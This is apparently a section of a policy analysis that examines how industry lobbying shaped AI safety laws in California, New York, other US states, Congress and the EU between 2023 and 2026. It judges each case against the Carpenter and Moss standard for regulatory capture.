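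### Government testing bodies in Britain and the United States

Governments can reduce this dependence by employing their own testers. Britain and the United States both announced institutes to do this in November 2023. Since 2025 the British one has been called the AI Security Institute and the American one the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The British institute has had much more money than the American one. In 2025 it reported a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million for 2024, roughly a ninth as much, though the institute can also borrow expertise from other parts of government. In November 2024 it formed a task force with the defence and energy departments and other agencies to test models for threats to national security. Even the British budget would have paid for only about two days of OpenAI's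 computing in 2025.

More money would not get the institutes access to unreleased models, because neither government gave its institute the legal power to demand it. Developers had promised at the British AI safety summit in 2023 to let governments test their models before release. Politico's *Rishi Sunak promised to make AI safe. Big Tech's not playing ball* reported in April 2024 that most of the leading companies had not yet done so. Access improved later that year, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in August and the two institutes jointly tested a new model from each company before its release.

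When access is voluntary, the developer decides which version testers receive, how long they have and how much they learn about its training. Unlike many academics, a government institute doesn't need the developers' money, but if it publishes a finding that embarrasses a company, it may get less time with that company's next model. A legal right to examine the most capable models before release would remove that risk, which hiring more testers cannot do.

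## What happened to the laws that money was spent on

Lobbyists try to change what laws say, so the successive drafts of a bill are the most direct evidence of whether political money works. A researcher can start with a bill's first draft, collect the written requests from companies and advocates, and see whose requests the final text meets. Political scientists call the result "preference attainment".

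A match between a lobbying request and a change to a bill doesn't prove influence. A trade group may ask for a longer reporting deadline because a committee aide has already told it that one is coming. Lobbyists also ask for more than they want, so they have something to give up. This comparison also misses any strict rule that a legislator left out of the first draft to avoid a fight.

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), because they thought scholars alleged capture too readily. Anyone who says that an industry captured a rule should do the following:

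- say what the public interest required, in a form that others can dispute
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
- show that the industry intended this and worked for it, effectively enough to have plausibly caused much of the change

They call capture strong if the public would be better off with no regulation, and weak if the industry made a rule worse but the rule still does more good than harm.

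The first requirement is the hardest to meet for AI laws. People who fear a catastrophe and people who think one unlikely may agree that a company got an audit rule removed but disagree about whether the public lost anything.

### California's SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The text in AGORA, a database of AI laws, covers models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million to train (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). Developers would have needed a written safety protocol, the ability to shut a model down and, from 2026, a yearly outside audit. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon.

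Google opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it, Meta had "concerns" and IBM opposed it outright, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. All the major AI companies either lobbied against it or belonged to a trade group that did, although a member may disagree with its group.

The clearest case of a request being granted came before the bill reached the governor. In August 2024 Wiener accepted several changes that Anthropic had asked for. He dropped a planned state division for frontier models and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care". Anthropic appears to have spent little to get these changes, since 2025 was the first year in which it reported any state lobbying expenses, according to CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026).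 It had technical knowledge, and its possible support was valuable to Wiener. He conceded less to other companies with large lobbying budgets, though they had asked for more.

In the months before SB 1047 was vetoed, Google spent most of its California lobbying money on other bills. The company reported spending more than $10.7 million in the third quarter of 2024, the largest quarterly lobbying total in the state in a decade. CalMatters (2024) found that $9.75 million went to two associations, which advertised against bills that would have made technology companies pay for journalism. That leaves about $1 million for everything else Google lobbied on, including SB 1047. California does not require companies to report spending by bill, so there is no exact figure for SB 1047 alone. OpenAI spent nearly $140,000 on state lobbying in all of 2024.

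The legislature passed SB 1047 despite this opposition, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill chose which models to regulate by their cost and computing power, which could give the public "a false sense of security" about smaller models that might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model was being used in a risky setting. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

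Newsom's first objection cannot have been decisive by itself, because the law he signed a year later uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations. This suggests that he objected more to the bill's duties than to how it selected models. He might reply that a badly chosen threshold does less damage when it triggers only disclosure, and that the later law requires a state department to review its definitions every year.

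CalChamber (2024) thanked Newsom and said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation". Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, took the opposite view in *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024). SB 1047 meets part of the Carpenter and Moss standard because the companies got the result they wanted, but it is less clear whether they caused it. Newsom pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, and a governor can worry about losing them without being lobbied. Several California Democrats in Congress had also opposed the bill.

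### SB 53, the law that replaced it

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their June 2025 report. The bill focuses on transparency. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 2025 hearing, covers the bill and stricter amendments the committee was proposing. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) has the text Newsom signed. Comparing them with SB 1047 shows how the duties changed.

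| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 with the July amendments | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Forbidden | Allowed, but the developer must explain a release that poses a catastrophic risk | Allowed; the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Risk assessments of models used inside the company | Covered by the general safety duties | Published on the company's website | Summaries sent to the state in confidence |
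| Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make it work | Reported if it raised the risk of critical harm | Reported within 15 days | Reported only if somebody dies or is injured |
| Revenue above which the full duties apply | No revenue test | $100 million a year | $500 million a year |
| Size of the catastrophe | Mass casualties, or $500 million of damage in some cases | More than 100 people killed or seriously hurt, or $1 billion of damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or $1 billion of damage |

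Most of the changes between July and September suited developers. Few voters would notice a change like the one on stolen weights. If a criminal gang copied a frontier model, this clause would not require the developer to tell the state until the theft had led to physical harm.

Some changes made the law stricter. The lower casualty threshold means developers must assess a wider range of risks. The signed law also requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). Developers with less than $500 million in revenue still have to publish a short report on each new frontier model.

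The published analyses don't show who asked legislators to remove the audits. In July the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology groups opposed the bill "unless amended". They seem the most likely to have asked, but the Chamber and seven other business groups were still listed as opponents on 9 September, after the rewrite. If legislators dropped the audits to win these groups over, they failed. The committee's explanation for waiting until 2030 was that there were too few AI auditors, and legislators may have decided to leave the whole question for later.

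Anthropic had proposed an early form of the revenue exemption. OpenAI had asked California to align the law with other standards. The signed version lets a developer meet the incident-reporting requirement by following a federal rule if the state finds that rule at least equivalent. This is narrower than a general exemption for companies that follow federal standards.

CalMatters found that in 2025 Meta spent at least $4.6 million lobbying state officials and Google more than $3.5 million, while Anthropic and TechEquity, a nonprofit that supported SB 53, spent about $200,000 each. OpenAI spent about $155,000. These sums cover lobbying on every subject, not just SB 53. The bill had 48 listed supporters and eight listed opponents. The supporters included the California Democratic Party, labour unions, the University of California and several AI safety groups. The state senate had passed an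 earlier version by 37 votes to none.

SB 53 could count as a defeat for the public compared with SB 1047, because developers stayed free to release risky models and avoided audits. It could also count as a gain compared with having no law, because it gave developers binding duties that most of them had previously accepted only as promises. Wiener's office said in a California State Senate press release that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments", and its sponsors told legislators that the requirements were minimal next to what companies were already doing. Under Carpenter and Moss's standard, this could be called weak capture if someone could show that companies had the audits removed. It could not be called strong capture, because even the people who wanted SB 1047 thought SB 53 was better than nothing.

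### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Alphabet and Meta concentrated their lobbying spending in the state on bills like this one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025). Nobody has published a figure for spending on the act alone.

In New York, a governor can sign a bill after legislative leaders promise to amend it the following year. Governor Kathy Hochul did this in December 2025, so she and the leaders settled the final text in private after the legislature's public vote. The version that passed barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 had. The agreed version dropped that ban and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The law now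 applies to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, as in California.

New York kept some stricter rules. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days unless somebody is in immediate danger. The agreement also created an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

Almost every change brought New York's act closer to California's SB 53, and there are two plausible explanations. One is pressure from companies, which had complained for months about a "patchwork" of state laws. Short of a veto, a copy of California's law was the mildest result they could expect. The other is that Hochul wanted a law that would be easier to defend. President Trump had signed an order against state AI laws just over a week earlier, and a law that matched California's would be safer than one that stood alone. Comparing her office's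 dated drafts with companies' letters would show who proposed each change first. The campaign against the act's author, Alex Bores, can't explain much of the rewrite, because most of the spending came in 2026, after the rewrite was done.

### Audits and company support

Illinois's SB 315, from 2026, requires the kind of audit that California dropped. This is evidence that the industry can't keep audits out of state bills whenever it wants. Developers may also have become less worried about audits by 2026, or a year of hacking incidents may have made legislators bolder.

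In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic backed two California bills on outside checks on AI, SB 813 and AB 1405. People often suspect that a rule must be weak if the companies it covers support it, and the original 2025 version of SB 813 gave some grounds for this. Under that version, the state would have approved private bodies to certify AI models, and a developer could have used its certificate as a defence in lawsuits over injuries or damage. Companies might want that protection even if certification did little for safety.

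AB 1405 fits the suspicion less well. The bill originally would have required AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules of conduct. Honest auditors would make it harder for a developer to buy a favorable report. But rules about auditors place little burden on developers as long as nobody has to hire one, so a company's support for AB 1405 would be more impressive if the company also supported compulsory audits.

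### The attempts to block state laws

In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in a budget bill, which could pass the Senate with fewer than 60 votes. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

Senators were less united than the vote suggests. Negotiations over a shorter moratorium had just collapsed, and once it was clear that the measure would lose, its supporters had little reason to vote for it. Even Ted Cruz, who had led the effort, voted to remove it. Still, the technology companies that wanted the moratorium were seeking a change in the law, and they lost a prominent vote on it despite having far more lobbyists than their opponents. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) describes a second attempt that November, which also failed.

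President Trump then acted alone, signing an order on 11 December 2025 that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut off some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already override some of these laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to override state laws. A president can use an order to threaten a state with lawsuits and lost money, but only Congress or the courts can settle whether a state law stands.

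Meanwhile, the proposals in Congress became narrower. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a bill that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That month 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze. The FRONTIER Act, which the pair introduced on 23 July, covers only developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It would stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect children and regulate businesses that use AI.

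SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely mainly on transparency and incident reports, and Illinois's SB 315 adds audits, so a narrow bill could still block most new state laws of these kinds. On 19 November, after Democrats had won both chambers, Trahan published an outline that reversed this by proposing "floor preemption", in which a federal law would set a minimum and leave stronger state laws in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. Her version would also expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build new ones.

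The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, still wants a single national rulebook. It estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, of which some $561 billion would come from extra tax revenue due to faster use of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions. But in eighteen months the industry's side went from a ten-year ban on state rules to a bill that might leave the strictest state rules untouched.

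Public opinion probably contributed to this, as did the Democrats' victory in November, which had many causes besides AI. State governments also defended their own powers. A Republican legislator may oppose preemption because it takes authority from the state, whatever he thinks of AI companies.

### Utah, Colorado and Connecticut

State bills can also fail because of pressure from Washington. Utah's HB 286, sponsored by Republican Doug Fiefia, would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A Utah House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, and the bill died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The letter explains the bill's failure better than company money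 does, although companies may have lobbied the White House to send it.

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over it but before any court had ruled. The new law relies mainly on notices, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center says it removes "many important safety and testing requirements". A lawsuit costs a company far less than an election campaign, and here the federal government shared the work. But Governor Jared Polis had voiced doubts about the original law when he signed it, so the suits may only have sped up a change he already wanted.

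In Connecticut the industry relied on ordinary lobbying and lost. The trade group CCIA spoke against SB 5, a broad AI bill, at a hearing in March 2026 and asked for a veto in May, but Governor Ned Lamont signed it. The outcomes in the three states suggest that federal threats may matter more than a trade group's lobbying, though Lamont, a Democrat, had less reason than Utah's Republicans to listen to the White House.

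### No federal law on AI safety

By December 2026 Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the head of CCIA, a privacy advocate and Fiefia all doubted that Congress would pass one within a year.

The lack of a federal law is a result of the political contest, but neither side got everything it wanted. Developers who oppose federal safety rules have avoided them, but they have also failed to get a national standard that would override state laws, so they must now follow rules in California and soon in New York. Advocates got state laws but failed in Washington. Blocking a law is easier than passing one, which explains why both sides failed to get the federal law they wanted. Anyone who attributes the outcome to industry money also has to explain why the same companies could stop federal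 safety rules but not pass a national standard.

The elections have not removed the obstacle. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, so they need at least four Republicans to reach 60 votes. Jesse Hunt of Leading the Future reminded his opponents, in a statement quoted by NDTV Profit, that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". President Trump could also veto any bill that passes.

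Without a statute, federal agencies have made some of the most important decisions about AI case by case. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, whose models went offline while the company negotiated, and the government also delayed the release of an OpenAI model, according to Axios. Developers are still subject to federal power, but they deal with it in private meetings, where a company with lobbyists has a large advantage over an advocacy group that may not know a meeting is happening.

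Chip exports are an example of this. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China. By May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its rival AMD, though none had shipped. Lau and colleagues describe how a scandal involving Huang drew attention to the sales in November 2026, and members of both parties tried to add stricter controls to the annual defence bill. Nvidia had more success when it was dealing with a few officials than after the sales became news. This timing closely fits the quiet-politics view, but the scandal also raised national security questions that would have troubled Congress in any case.

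### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal put the heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. After ChatGPT appeared, lawmakers had to decide how to treat general-purpose models, which people can use for almost anything.

Documents published by TIME in 2023 show that OpenAI told European officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not itself a high-risk system. The final law likewise does not classify general-purpose models as high-risk merely because someone could use them for high-risk purposes. Microsoft and Google had made similar arguments. The position also has a sensible basis, since a model that writes poems and screens job applicants poses different risks in each role.

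Developers also failed to avoid binding rules for general-purpose models. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed leaving the developers of these models to codes of conduct instead. The French developer Mistral had pressed for this, with help from Cédric O, a former digital minister who advised the company. Mistral was only months old and its lobbying budget was tiny compared with Google's, but it had access to ministers and could present itself as Europe's hope of competing with America. The final law still has binding duties for general-purpose models, and the strictest apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold.

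Corporate Europe Observatory, a group critical of corporate lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials in 2023, 84 of them with companies or trade associations. It later estimated that the technology industry spends €151 million a year lobbying in Brussels on all digital subjects. The EU still adopted binding rules, though they might have been stricter without this access and spending.

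The industry did better on timing. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU for a two-year pause on its duties for general-purpose models and high-risk uses. The duties for general-purpose models took effect that August as planned. But in 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as machinery and medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028.

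Companies therefore got 12 to 16 months of the 24-month delay they had asked for, and no delay for the models that frontier developers make. The main beneficiaries are businesses that build or use AI for hiring, lending and similar purposes. The Commission had a strong reason to recommend the same delay and might have done so without any lobbying, because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. One way to test this is to check whether companies slowed work on the standards, since their employees sit on many of the committees that write them.

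### What the cases have in common

Nobody has counted news coverage of all these laws, so the levels of public attention in the table are rough judgements.

| Case | Public attention | Money on each side | Change in the text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | High | About $1 million at most from Google in the busiest quarter; advocates' spending unknown | Softer duties after Anthropic's requests | Veto |
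| SB 53 | Moderate; low for the details | Meta $4.6 million and Google $3.5 million on all state lobbying; TechEquity about $200,000 | Lost audits and some reporting duties; gained a wider definition of catastrophe | Law |
| RAISE Act | Moderate; low for the final talks | Heavy lobbying by Alphabet and Meta; no total | Lost its ban on risky releases; fines cut by nine-tenths | Law |
| Federal preemption | High | Far more corporate lobbyists than others; large election funds on both sides | From a ten-year ban to a possible federal minimum | Not passed |
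| Utah's HB 286 | Low outside the state | Unknown | None of note | Died after a White House letter |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | High among specialists | €151 million a year from the technology industry on all EU digital policy | Not high-risk in themselves, but binding duties added | Law |
| EU delay of high-risk duties | Low | As above | 12 to 16 months of the two years requested | Law |

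These outcomes best support the view that money matters when few people are watching. The industry's side lost the 99 to 1 vote, while California and New York removed duties that developers disliked, in negotiations that few voters followed. SB 1047 is the main exception, because developers got their way on a famous bill, but they were defending the status quo and needed to persuade only the governor.

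Nearly every late revision in California and New York favored developers, which gives some support to the belief that industry money distorts policy. But the amounts spent do not match the results. Anthropic won its changes to SB 1047 without reporting any state lobbying, governments listened to Mistral when it was a few months old, and SB 53 became law in a year when Meta spent $4.6 million in Sacramento. Knowledge and access seem to have mattered more than budget size, although only a company with a great deal of money can build a frontier model and acquire that knowledge.

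The other two views fit the evidence less well. Small advocacy groups did sponsor SB 53, as critics of the safety movement would expect, but unions and the state's ruling party also backed it. Anthropic's support for a law that matched its own practice is consistent with the suspicion that developers write their own rules, but most of the industry's trade groups opposed the law to the end.

These cases are too few and too alike to settle the matter. Newsom's veto led to SB 53, Hochul then brought the RAISE Act closer to SB 53, and Utah's bill used the same threshold, so the American laws are closer to one case than to several independent ones. They are also all well known, so the list would miss any bill that companies stopped before its first hearing. CCIA counted 1,134 AI bills in state legislatures in 2025, of which 131 became law. Researchers could draw a hundred of these bills at random,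 record each side's written requests, and have people who don't know which side made each request judge whether the final text met it.
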